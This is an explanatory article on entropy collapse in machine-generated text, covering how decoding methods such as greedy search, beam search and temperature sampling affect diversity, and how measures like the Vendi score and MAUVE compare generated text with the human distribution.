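# Entropy collapse in machine-generated text, and its effect on matching the human data distribution

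## What does it mean for generated text to have lower entropy than human text?

In information theory, the entropy of a source is the average unpredictability of its output. A fair coin has one bit of entropy per toss, while a two-headed coin has none because it always lands heads. The same measure applies to text generators. If a generator is asked the same question a hundred times, its answers may vary as widely as those of a hundred people, or it may give the same answer every time. *Entropy collapse* is a large fall in the entropy of a generator's output, so that it produces nearly the same text each time. Researchers also call it mode collapse, diversity collapse or homogenization.

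Entropy collapse matters most when machine-written text stands in for human text, for instance as training data for another model. The texts as a group should then follow the human *data distribution*, the distribution over texts from which human data come, so that common things stay common and rare things still appear occasionally. A collapsed generator fails at this even if a reader can find no fault in any single text.

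Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether low variety is a defect depends on the purpose of the task. A question about the capital of France has one right answer, so variation is error, while a request for story ideas calls for variation. Because no fixed amount of entropy is right for all text, the useful comparison is with the spread of human answers to the same prompt.

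### How a language model produces text

Nearly all current text generators are language models. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

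The program reads the prompt, computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one token, appends it and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. The rule for picking is the *decoding* method. *Sampling* draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up one time in five. *Argmax decoding* is meant to find the most probable output. Its usual forms are greedy search, which takes the most probable token at every step, and beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and returns the most probable one.

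*Temperature* gives a range of settings between these. The model first computes a raw score u for each token, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it with the temperature t as a divisor:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

Sampling at temperature t raises each of the original probabilities to the power 1/t and rescales them to sum to one. At t = 1 nothing changes. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, one above 1 flattens it, and as t approaches 0 sampling turns into greedy search. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) shows pairs of samples from a model of news text at several temperatures. At 2.0 the syntax broke down. At 1.0 the sentences were grammatical but often made little sense as a whole, and at 0.7 they were both readable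 and different from each other. At 0 the two samples were the same sentence.

The model's probabilities come from *maximum-likelihood training*, which adjusts the model to give the text in a data set the highest possible probability. If this worked perfectly, sampling at temperature 1 would reproduce the human distribution.

### Surprisal, entropy and divergence

Suppose that people answer the question "What do you drink at breakfast?" in three ways: coffee with probability 0.5, tea with probability 0.3 and juice with probability 0.2. The *surprisal* of an answer y is its negative log-probability, −log₂ p(y), in bits. Coffee carries 1 bit, tea 1.74 and juice 2.32. *Entropy* is the average surprisal:

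H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

For the breakfast question, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits. It would be zero if everybody drank coffee, and would reach its maximum of 1.58 bits if all three answers were equally common.

Now let a generator answer with probabilities q in place of p. *Cross-entropy* is the average surprisal of human answers when the generator's probabilities supply the logarithm:

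H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y)

It is never smaller than H(p), and the excess is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

This is the *forward* KL divergence because it averages over the human distribution, which is the target. The *reverse* KL divergence, D(q ‖ p), swaps the two distributions and averages over the generator's own outputs. Maximum-likelihood training minimizes cross-entropy on human text, and H(p) is fixed, so it also minimizes the forward divergence.

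*Perplexity* is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits, which is usually measured per token. A generator that matched the breakfast answers perfectly would have a perplexity of 2^1.49 ≈ 2.8, equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely answers.

Four imperfect generators show how the quantities come apart:

| Source of the answers | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Entropy (bits) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
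|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 1.23 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Argmax | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 1.00 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 1.56 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Preferences reversed | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 1.49 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the argmax row, the forward divergence is infinite because people sometimes say "tea" or "juice" and the generator never does. Both answers lie outside the generator's *support*, the set of outputs to which it gives non-zero probability. The reverse divergence is only 1 bit because "coffee" is a common answer among people. Forward KL penalizes a generator for leaving out things people say, while reverse KL penalizes it for output that people would rarely or never produce.

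### Next token, whole output, corpus

Writers on this subject use "entropy" and "diversity" for three different quantities, and a generator can be low on one and high on another.

The entropy of the next token is the spread of the model's probabilities at a single step. The entropy of the whole output is the spread over complete answers to one prompt, and it equals the sum of the next-token entropies, each averaged over the texts that could precede it:

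H(Y | x) = Σₜ E[ H(Yₜ | x, Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁) ]

Low entropy per token does not by itself show that a generator repeats itself. For example, a generator might always reply "I usually have coffee", "I usually have tea" or "I usually have juice", choosing the drink according to the human probabilities. Counting the full stop, the reply has five tokens, and four of them are certain. The choice of drink accounts for all 1.49 bits of entropy, so the average is only 0.30 bits per token. A thousand-token essay with the same average has an entropy of 300 bits, which allows an enormous number of different essays. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguishes the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, and finds that successive stages of training affect them differently.

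Software applies temperature one token at a time, which, as Caccia and colleagues point out, is not the same as applying it to the probabilities of whole texts. Their token-by-token samples had less entropy near the beginning of sentences than they would have had if temperature were applied to whole sentences. The exact version is impractical to compute because it requires a sum over every possible text.

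Variety across a corpus is a third matter, because a corpus usually holds answers to many prompts. Let X be a randomly chosen prompt and let f be a deterministic generator, one that always returns the same output for the same prompt. For every single prompt its output entropy is zero. Its corpus can still be varied: a thousand different prompts may yield a thousand different texts. But all of that variety comes from the prompts, and it cannot exceed theirs. Since X fixes f(X), the pair (X, f(X)) has the same entropy as X alone, and splitting the entropy of the pair the other way round gives

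H(X) = H(f(X)) + H(X | f(X)) ≥ H(f(X))

because no entropy is negative. With a thousand equally likely prompts, H(X) is 9.97 bits, and no deterministic generator can produce a corpus with more. If people answer each prompt in three ways with the breakfast probabilities, and no answer serves two prompts, the human corpus has 9.97 + 1.49 = 11.45 bits (after rounding). Sampling closes such a gap by adding randomness of its own. The bound has little force where prompts are long and highly varied, since H(X) is then very large, and it tightens to zero when somebody sends the same prompt ten thousand times.

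Experiments often report two of these levels separately, as *per-input* and *across-input* diversity. *ORPO* (2024), a paper on training language models from human preferences, measured the first by comparing eight answers to the same prompt and the second by comparing one answer from each prompt. Models trained with its method gave the least varied answers per prompt. Yet one of them, built on the small model Phi-2, gave more varied answers across prompts than the same model trained with a rival method. *ORPO* interprets this as a sign that the model's answers were more specific to the instruction. A nearly deterministic generator can show this same pattern when its prompts differ, and a study has to measure both levels to detect it.

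### Why judgements of quality cannot detect a collapse

The obvious way to test a generator is to score the quality of its outputs and average the scores. Let s(y) be any measure of how good a single text y is, whether it comes from a panel of readers or a formula, and let q(y) be the probability that the generator produces y. The average score is then Σ q(y) s(y), which is highest when the generator always produces the text with the highest score. A generator that matched the human distribution perfectly would score lower, because people also write middling sentences.

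Researchers met this problem in practice with generative adversarial networks (GANs), generators trained against a second network that learns to tell their output from real data. Much of the early work on GANs for text reported BLEU, a score for how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. Caccia and colleagues note that one good sentence, generated over and over, gets a perfect BLEU score. They also examined a synthetic test in which the data came from a fixed neural network, the "oracle", whose exact probabilities could be used to measure quality. The published GANs had an average surprisal under the oracle of between 6.91 and 8.74, where lower is better. An ordinary maximum-likelihood model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, but 5.50 at temperature 0.4, which was better than every GAN. Its best score, 4.58, came at temperature 0.001, where it produced the same sequence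 every time.

Careful human readers also fail to detect low entropy when they judge sentences one at a time. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) explains why. Suppose human text is spread evenly over a set of good sentences, and a judge must decide whether a person or a machine produced each sentence. A judge who doesn't know the machine's distribution does best by calling every sentence from the set human. That judge is wrong half the time, whether the generator is perfect or can only return a single sentence from the set. The second generator's defect is that it never produces the other sentences, and the judge cannot detect this by examining the one it does produce.

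A score called HUSE accounts for both human ratings and diversity. A classifier tries to distinguish machine text from human text based on how typical crowdworkers judged each sentence to be and how probable the generator makes it. The score is twice the classifier's error rate, so 1 means that machine and human text are indistinguishable. For a system that wrote headlines, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the component based on human ratings from 0.58 to 0.92. But the diversity component, which measures what those ratings don't capture, fell from 0.95 to 0.34, and the combined score fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

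### Measures of variety

Several measures use only the generated texts and quantify how much they differ from one another. The oldest are based on word counts. *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n tokens) divided by the total number of n-grams. *Self-BLEU* applies BLEU to each generated text with the other generated texts as references, so a high value means that the texts repeat one another. In the experiments of Holtzman and colleagues with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, human text had a Self-BLEU of 0.31, text from greedy search 0.50, and text from plain sampling 0.28. Such counts take little compute and are easy to check, but they measure only wording, so ten paraphrases of one idea score as varied, and so does a random jumble of words.

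Measures of diversity in meaning start from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The most popular measure is the average distance between all pairs of texts in a sample. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) shows that this average responds little to added variety once a sample is already diverse. If a sample is divided evenly among k completely different kinds of text, the average distance on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1 − 1/k, counting each text's comparison with itself. The average is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, and it can rise by at most 0.125 more however many kinds are added.

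Their own measure avoids this. For n texts, put the similarity of every pair into an n-by-n table K, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for completely different ones. Divide the table by n, compute its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which are non-negative and sum to one, and treat them as probabilities:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score is an effective number of different outputs. It runs from 1, when all the texts are the same, to n, when no two have anything in common. Ten breakfast answers with five coffees, three teas and two juices give eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if the three drinks count as completely different. The score is then 2.8, equal to the perplexity. At temperature 0.5 it approaches 2.35 as the sample grows, and under argmax it is 1. The score falls if the similarity function counts tea and coffee as partly alike, whereas plain entropy over answers doesn't account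 for similarity.

The Vendi score uses no human text, so sixteen unrelated pieces of nonsense would score close to sixteen. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using it with a measure of quality. The score also cannot exceed the number of samples, so sixteen answers per prompt can never show more than sixteen kinds of answer.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items. The sets varied in one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how different the categories were from one another. The test was whether each measure ranked the sets in the right order. On sentences from Wikipedia, graph entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. Average pairwise distance did so much worse that the paper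 recommends against using it. No measure responded to one property alone, and some results depended on the embedding model. For example, average distance tracked the number of categories poorly with two of the models and reasonably well with a third. A small difference between two generators on a single embedding measure is therefore weak evidence that one is more diverse than the other.

Researchers now commonly report several measures side by side. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used n-gram counts, embedding distance, logical contradiction between answers and the Vendi score on the same models. Together, these measures showed that wording stayed varied while meaning narrowed.

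### Measures of the match with human text

Variety measures can compare a generator with human text only if they are also computed on a human sample. Even then, two collections can be equally varied and have nothing in common. Measuring how closely the generator matches the human distribution is harder, because the true probabilities of human text are unknown and we have only samples. A good model's cross-entropy on human text equals the human entropy plus a KL divergence, which is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore an upper bound on the human entropy, but we don't know how large the divergence is.

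One approach scores generated and human text with the same language model and compares the perplexities. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 to score both human text and its own output. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, greedy text 1.50, beam-search text 1.48 and plainly sampled text 22.73. They argue that the best decoding method is the one whose perplexity is closest to the human figure, not the lowest. The relative size of the gaps depends on the scale. In raw perplexity, greedy search and plain sampling miss the human value by about the same amount, 10.9 and 10.4, but in bits per token, greedy text is 3.0 below human text and sampled text is 0.9 above it.

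A deeper problem with perplexity under an outside model is that it reduces a distribution to one average, which very different texts can share. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) built a decoder to exploit this. It chose the first 15 percent of the tokens completely at random, then picked the rest to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. The output was worthless, but its perplexity matched the human value almost exactly.

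Pillutla and colleagues propose MAUVE, a measure that compares a whole sample of generated text with a whole sample of human text. It uses the two directions of KL divergence to measure two kinds of error: text that people would not write, and human text that the generator cannot produce. Either divergence can be infinite when the supports differ, so MAUVE compares each distribution with a mixture of both. In the argmax case of the breakfast example, an equal mixture gives coffee 0.75, tea 0.15 and juice 0.10. The human distribution's divergence from that mixture is 0.21 bits and the generator's is 0.42, so both are finite. Varying the proportions of the mixture traces a curve, and the score is the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect match. For real text, MAUVE embeds thousands of human and generated passages, groups the embeddings into clusters (500 by default), and treats the share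 of passages in each cluster as a probability.

On GPT-2 continuations of web text, greedy search had a MAUVE score of 0.016, plain sampling 0.88 and nucleus sampling 0.94. Nucleus sampling, a method from Holtzman and colleagues, draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a fixed total probability. The decoder whose text had misleadingly good perplexity scored 0.06. MAUVE scores also had a rank correlation of 0.95 with readers' judgements of how human-like the texts were. The scores depend on the clustering and on a scaling constant, so they are useful for ranking systems under one set-up but mean little across set-ups.

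MAUVE can also miss low entropy on individual prompts because it pools texts across prompts. A generator could draw one answer to each prompt from the human distribution, store it, and return it every time. Its entropy for any given prompt would be zero, but with one output per prompt, its corpus would be statistically the same as a human one and would get a near-perfect MAUVE score.

The reverse language-model score is the measure closest to the use of generated text as data. It is computed by training a new language model on the generated text and measuring that model's cross-entropy on human text. The new model can't learn what the generator leaves out, so its cross-entropy is higher when the human text contains the missing material. Caccia and colleagues stopped lowering the temperature in their experiments when this score became as poor as that of a model that only counts how often each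 word occurs. For their maximum-likelihood model, this happened at a temperature below 0.5. By then, a model trained on the generated text learned almost nothing about how words combine. The score has the drawback that every comparison requires training a model. It also can't distinguish garbled text from repetitive text, because both raise the cross-entropy.

### Two claims about lower entropy

Argmax decoding and reinforcement learning are both said to lower the entropy of generated text. For a single prompt, this is true of argmax decoding by definition, because an exact argmax has an entropy of zero. The open questions are how far the resulting corpus departs from human text, and why the most probable text is so unlike what people write. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts its probabilities towards outputs with a high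 reward. The claim is that this lowers the entropy of the model's distribution itself, so that even faithful sampling at temperature 1 gives less variety than before.

Neither claim, if true, proves that the text matches human writing less well, because a generator can also be too random, and lowering its entropy can then improve the match. Suppose training had produced the breakfast generator at temperature 2, which has an entropy of 1.56 bits. Sampling from that model at temperature 0.5 lowers the entropy to 1.49 bits and restores the human distribution exactly. Equal entropy doesn't prove a match either. The generator with reversed preferences has exactly the same entropy as the human distribution, but it is further from that distribution, by forward KL, than every other generator in the table except argmax.

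Before any adjustment, language models often produce text that is more random than human text. The sampled GPT-2 text, for example, had a perplexity of 22.73, against 12.38 for human text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had models of up to about 70 billion parameters continue encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs. They compared the entropy of each model's continuations with its cross-entropy on the human originals. The two are equal in a well-calibrated model. In *base models*, which have had no training beyond the initial fit to text, the entropy per token was too high and rose as the text grew longer, while the cross-entropy on human text stayed level or fell slightly. They attribute this to an accumulation of small errors. The model's own slightly odd output becomes context, which makes its next prediction a little less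 certain. On prose, the problem was about as severe in larger models as in small ones.

A small KL divergence does little to guarantee that a model's entropy is close to its cross-entropy on human text. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a worst-case bound on the difference, and for any fixed level of accuracy the bound grows faster than the length of the text.

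In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, lowering the temperature reduced the entropy of generated text until it equalled the cross-entropy on human text at some setting below 1. But it also raised the cross-entropy, which means the models covered human writing less well. Training on instructions and example answers also lowered the entropy and raised the cross-entropy. In some of the largest models, the entropy fell below the calibrated level after this training, though the pattern varied between model families.

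## Why does argmax decoding choose text that is more predictable than human writing?

The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, so the most probable text is the one with the smallest total. Argmax decoding searches for that text, so it avoids unlikely tokens where it can. People use mostly fairly predictable words but also some unpredictable ones, and a faithful sample of human writing contains the unpredictable ones at their usual rate. The damage from leaving them out depends on the search method, the length of the text and the number of good answers the prompt allows.

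### Greedy search and beam search

Suppose a model answers the breakfast question in one or two words. Its first token is "Black" with probability 0.6 or "Juice" with probability 0.4. After "Black" comes "coffee" (0.55) or "tea" (0.45), and the answer ends after any of the three drinks. Greedy search takes "Black" and then "coffee", an answer with probability 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. It misses "Juice", which has probability 0.40, because it never revises a choice. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) points out that the most probable text may need a token that is second-best at its own step but is followed by more probable tokens.

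Beam search lowers this risk by keeping several candidates. With a beam of width n, it works as follows:

1. Start with a single empty text, whose log-probability is zero.
2. Extend every unfinished text in the beam with every token in the vocabulary, adding the token's log-probability to the text's score.
3. Keep the n texts with the highest scores, including finished ones, and discard the rest.
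4. If the best text in the beam is finished, return it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

A beam of width 1 is greedy search. A beam of width 2 keeps both "Black" and "Juice" after the first round. In the second round it compares "Juice" (0.40, finished), "Black coffee" (0.33) and "Black tea" (0.27), and returns "Juice". Beam search still makes mistakes in step 3, when it discards a text whose continuation would have made up for a low-probability start.

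Nobody can check every possible text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, nevertheless computed the exact argmax for a translation model. Adding a token can never raise a text's probability, so an exact search can abandon any partial text that is already less probable than the best finished one. They ran this slow search on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German. Greedy search missed the most probable translation for 73.6 percent of the sentences, and a beam of width 10 missed it for 57.7 percent. Widening the beam to 100 only reduced the figure to 53.6 percent.

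### The most probable outcome is not a typical one

Even a perfect search on a perfect model would return text that is too predictable. Similarly, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is more likely on every toss, even though that sequence would almost never occur.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Bits per toss | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of getting any of them |
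|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 80 | 0.85 | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.00001 |
| 60 | 0.97 | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 0.08 |

Suppose a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time is tossed 100 times. All heads is 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but there are 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads. About 97 percent of the time, the number of heads falls between 50 and 70, and the sequence carries between 0.91 and 1.03 bits of information per toss, close to the coin's entropy of 0.97 bits per toss.

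By the *asymptotic equipartition property*, a typical sequence of n tokens from a source with entropy H per token has a probability of about 2^(−nH) (Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues, 2026, *All Repetition and No Creativity Makes GenAI a Dull Boy*). There are about 2^(nH) such sequences, and together they hold nearly all of the probability. The single most probable sequence, the *mode*, can lie well outside this *typical set*. For example, a program that perfectly learned the probabilities of a coin biased toward heads would produce only heads under argmax decoding.

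Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) apply this reasoning to text in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. Their *expected information hypothesis* is that readers find text human-like when its total surprisal is close to the entropy of human text, dull when the surprisal is lower, and hard to follow when it is higher. They generated stories and news summaries with several decoding methods, had five people rate each text, and estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 samples. The surprisal of the human originals and of the best-rated machine texts clustered around this entropy, while the worst-rated texts tended to have far less surprisal. Texts whose surprisal was within one standard deviation of the entropy also had higher average ratings than the rest.

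They call this evidence preliminary, and the formal theorem does not cover language models, because these models condition on everything written so far and eventually stop. Matching human surprisal also does not guarantee quality. Pillutla and colleagues built a decoder to match human perplexity, and it produced worthless text.

### Loops in open-ended text

In the coin example, the most probable sequence carries 24 percent fewer bits than a typical one. Holtzman and colleagues found a far larger gap in their 2019 experiments with GPT-2. The perplexities quoted earlier convert to 3.63 bits per token for human text and 0.58 for greedy text, which is 84 percent less.

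The difference arises because each token changes the probabilities of those that follow, unlike a toss. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability GPT-2 gives to a phrase rises each time the phrase is repeated, for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including randomly generated ones. Once repeating a phrase is the most probable continuation, greedy search repeats it, which makes the next repetition more probable still. They tested 5,000 continuations of web documents, each at most 200 tokens long, and counted a loop when a text ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy search looped in 73.66 percent of continuations, compared with 0.28 percent for human text and 0.22 percent for plain sampling. Beam search with a width of 16 looped in 28.94 percent. Wider beams looped less often, but mainly because their texts were shorter.

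Sima and colleagues relate repetition to entropy through Kac's lemma. Under this theorem, the average wait until a sequence recurs in a stationary random process is one divided by the sequence's probability. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a particular sequence of ten tosses with six heads recurs after 837 tosses on average. For a typical sequence of n tokens, the wait is about 2^(nH), where H is the entropy per token in bits, so the wait grows exponentially with entropy, and at zero entropy the sequence recurs immediately.

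Argmax decoding also changes word frequencies. In human text, a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank in the frequency list (Zipf's law). Holtzman and colleagues estimated the exponent at 0.93 for human text and for plain samples, and at 1.00 for greedy text, where common words take a larger share. The exponent alone is a weak test, because beam search had an exponent of 0.94, almost the human value, even though its full frequency curve was clearly different from the human one.

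"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" conjectures that human text avoids the most probable words because people try not to state the obvious, and that larger models trained in the same way won't remove the problem. That explanation may be true, but the same difference occurs without any communication. If a coin is biased toward heads, its most probable sequence is all heads, while its typical long sequences include tails. Larger models won't remove the excess predictability, since even a perfect model's most probable text is more predictable than its typical text. It is less certain that loops will persist, because they depend on how strongly a particular model responds to repetition.

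Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding*, measured the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each step and averaged it over a few steps at a time. On human text from Wikipedia, the average for the largest GPT-2 model stayed near 4.2 bits throughout. It fell sharply along greedy and beam-search continuations, so the model became more and more certain of its next token. Across many settings of sampling methods, the more often entropy fell below the human range, the more the text repeated itself, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation doesn't establish which comes first, because repetition also makes the next token easy to predict.

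*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reproduced the earlier finding that greedy decoding makes GPT-2's text much more repetitive than human text. It measured a repetition rate for three-token sequences of 0.83 in greedy GPT-2 text of 256 tokens, against 0.047 in human text. Sampling reduced GPT-2's rate to about 0.05.

Newer models also loop, even on tasks with a single right answer. *Reasoning models* write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Every reasoning model looped under greedy decoding, and within each family the larger models looped less. Size is not the only influence, because some ordinary instruction-tuned models barely looped while reasoning models from the same family looped heavily.

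Sampling prevents loops less reliably in these models than in GPT-2. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that next-token entropy in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model collapsed abruptly at the start of a loop. After that point, a random draw nearly always gives the same token as greedy search. Raising the temperature made loops less frequent, but loops of repeated numbers persisted even at temperature 1. On a benchmark of tasks prone to loops, most of the proprietary models tested had a loop rate above 15 percent. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude Opus 4.1 series, both from 2025.

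### Empty translations

In translation, the source sentence determines most of what the output should say, and beam search rarely loops. But exact search, which finds the model's most probable translation, often returns an empty one. Stahlberg and Byrne found that this happened for 51.8 percent of their sentences, and BLEU fell from 30.3 with a beam of width 10 to 2.1 with exact search. Exact search returned an empty translation for nearly every source sentence longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and more accurate model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8 percent of the sentences.

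As with the coin, the most probable output can be one that sampling rarely returns. Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.001 and spreads the rest evenly over a million good translations. The empty one is then about a thousand times as probable as any other, although sampling would return it only once in a thousand tries. A narrow beam usually misses it because the first step keeps only the few likeliest first tokens, and a stop token with a probability of 0.001 is rarely among them. A wide beam keeps it until the longer texts have become less probable. Holtzman and colleagues found the same effect in open-ended text, where the larger GPT-2 models stopped right after the prompt with beams of 64 or more.

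Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that the model is at fault because it fails to account for whether a translation conveys the meaning of the source. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blame the search for the mode (argmax decoding, also called MAP decoding). They compared beam-search translations, plain samples and human translations between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali. The samples were close to the human translations in average length and fairly close in their use of words and word pairs. The beam-search translations were usually too short, and on nearly every measure they matched the training data least closely of the three.

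Eikema and Aziz also show how little of the distribution the mode represents. On texts similar to the training data, 1,000 samples per sentence covered between 16 and 58 percent of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On Sinhala and Nepali texts from another domain, the samples covered less than 1 percent and included the beam-search output for fewer than one sentence in ten. When an empty translation was sampled at all, it appeared about once per 1,000 samples. When probability is spread this thinly, small errors in the model's estimates can determine which text has the highest probability. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) lists this among several explanations for bad modes.

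A sample that resembles the data statistically can still be a poor translation. On the test sets, single samples scored 22.4 on METEOR, a measure of overlap with a human translation, and beam search scored 28.6. When Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples per sentence and chose the one most similar to the others, the score was 28.8. The samples therefore contained good translations, but a randomly chosen one was often worse than the output of beam search. Beam search or a choice among samples is therefore better for a user who wants one translation, while plain samples are better for a corpus that has to follow the human distribution, because they match it more closely in length and wording.

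*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) offers a third explanation, in which bad training data can cause the problem even if the model is perfect. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a small share of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs, such as an empty text. A perfect model reproduces that share exactly. Because the bad share is split among only ten outputs and the rest among 2¹⁰⁰, a good abstract is the most likely output only if the bad share is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. With only 20 good outputs, as for a short sentence to translate, the bad share could be anything up to a third. The more good answers a prompt allows, the less contamination it takes for a bad output to become the most likely one.

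Their measurements fit this account. They extended exact search to the base model LLaMA-7B and ran it on 1,000 instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7 percent of them, compared with 16 percent for Alpaca and 7.7 percent for Guanaco, two versions of the model fine-tuned on data that always contain a full response. The prompts for which LLaMA's most probable response was not empty were mostly factual questions with one answer. In their translation model, the probability of an empty output fell as the source grew longer, but much more slowly than the probability of any single good translation.

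If good outputs exist but bad short ones are more probable, fixing the length should reveal the good ones. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable translations of a given length, up to 12 tokens, were nearly always fluent and relevant when the length allowed a full sentence. Stahlberg and Byrne had found something similar. On the part of their test set where it was feasible, exact search for a translation as long as the human one scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly above beam search's 37.0. Setting only a minimum length was not enough, because the outputs then clustered just above it. In translation, then, the most probable text can be good when something else sets its length, but it is still only one text for each source sentence.

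### Why beam search works for translation

Since exact search does so badly, beam search can't owe its success to being a good approximation of it. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell propose that it succeeds because it spreads information evenly. They write u(yₜ) for the surprisal of the token chosen at step t and add a penalty to the usual objective:

maximize log p(y | x) − λ Σₜ [u(yₜ) − minimum surprisal at step t]²

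With λ = 0, this is exact search. As λ grows without limit, the solution becomes the greedy search output, and a similar penalty on sets of texts gives beam search. The penalty rules out texts that achieve low total surprisal by including one very surprising step. The empty translation is the extreme case, because its only token has a probability of 0.001, or a surprisal of about 10 bits.

This links beam search to the *uniform information density* hypothesis in psycholinguistics, the hypothesis that when people can express the same content in several ways, they prefer the one that distributes information most evenly. For example, many English speakers prefer "the family that you cook for" to "the family you cook for". The word "that" marks the start of the relative clause, so "you" does not have to convey this information as well.

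In translation experiments, BLEU was higher when surprisal varied less within sentences. On English–French, ordinary beam search fell from 36.4 BLEU at width 5 to 14.7 at width 500. Penalties for uneven or high surprisal kept the score at about 36 even at width 500. This is good evidence that beam search's failure to find the most probable output helps translation by keeping out high-surprisal tokens.

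The account does not carry over to open-ended text. When greedy decoding gets stuck in a repetitive loop, surprisal is very even, close to zero at every step, yet the writing is poor. Human continuations of web text vary more in token probability than beam-search continuations do. The psycholinguistic hypothesis compares different ways of expressing the same content. In translation the source sentence roughly fixes that content, but the opening of a story does not determine what comes next.

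Arora and colleagues found the same division between tasks. Under beam search, next-token entropy mostly stayed in its normal range for translation and summarization, where the outputs also scored well. Entropy collapsed when the model continued Wikipedia articles, and dialogue fell in between. Even spread thus plausibly explains why beam search succeeds where the input determines most of the output. It doesn't make the outputs follow the human distribution, as the short translations in Eikema and Aziz's comparison show.

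### Plain sampling errs in the other direction

Argmax decoding does correct a real fault, which is that long samples from language models can be too random. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared the perplexity of four models on human text with the entropy of the models' own long samples, expressed on the same scale. The samples were more random in every case. For GPT-2, the figures were 23.7 on human text and 61.2 for its own samples, a difference of 1.4 bits per word. The excess grew over the length of the text, as it did in later tests by Cao and colleagues.

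One cause is maximum-likelihood training, which minimizes the forward KL divergence. In *MIXCE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that this divergence penalizes a model only weakly for producing text that nobody would write. If a model gives 1 percent of the probability at every step to nonsensical tokens and is otherwise perfect, its forward divergence is only −log₂ 0.99, or 0.014 bits per token. Yet 63 percent of its 100-token samples contain at least one such token, and a real model then has to continue from it. The reverse divergence would be infinite, because the model produces text that has zero probability in human writing.

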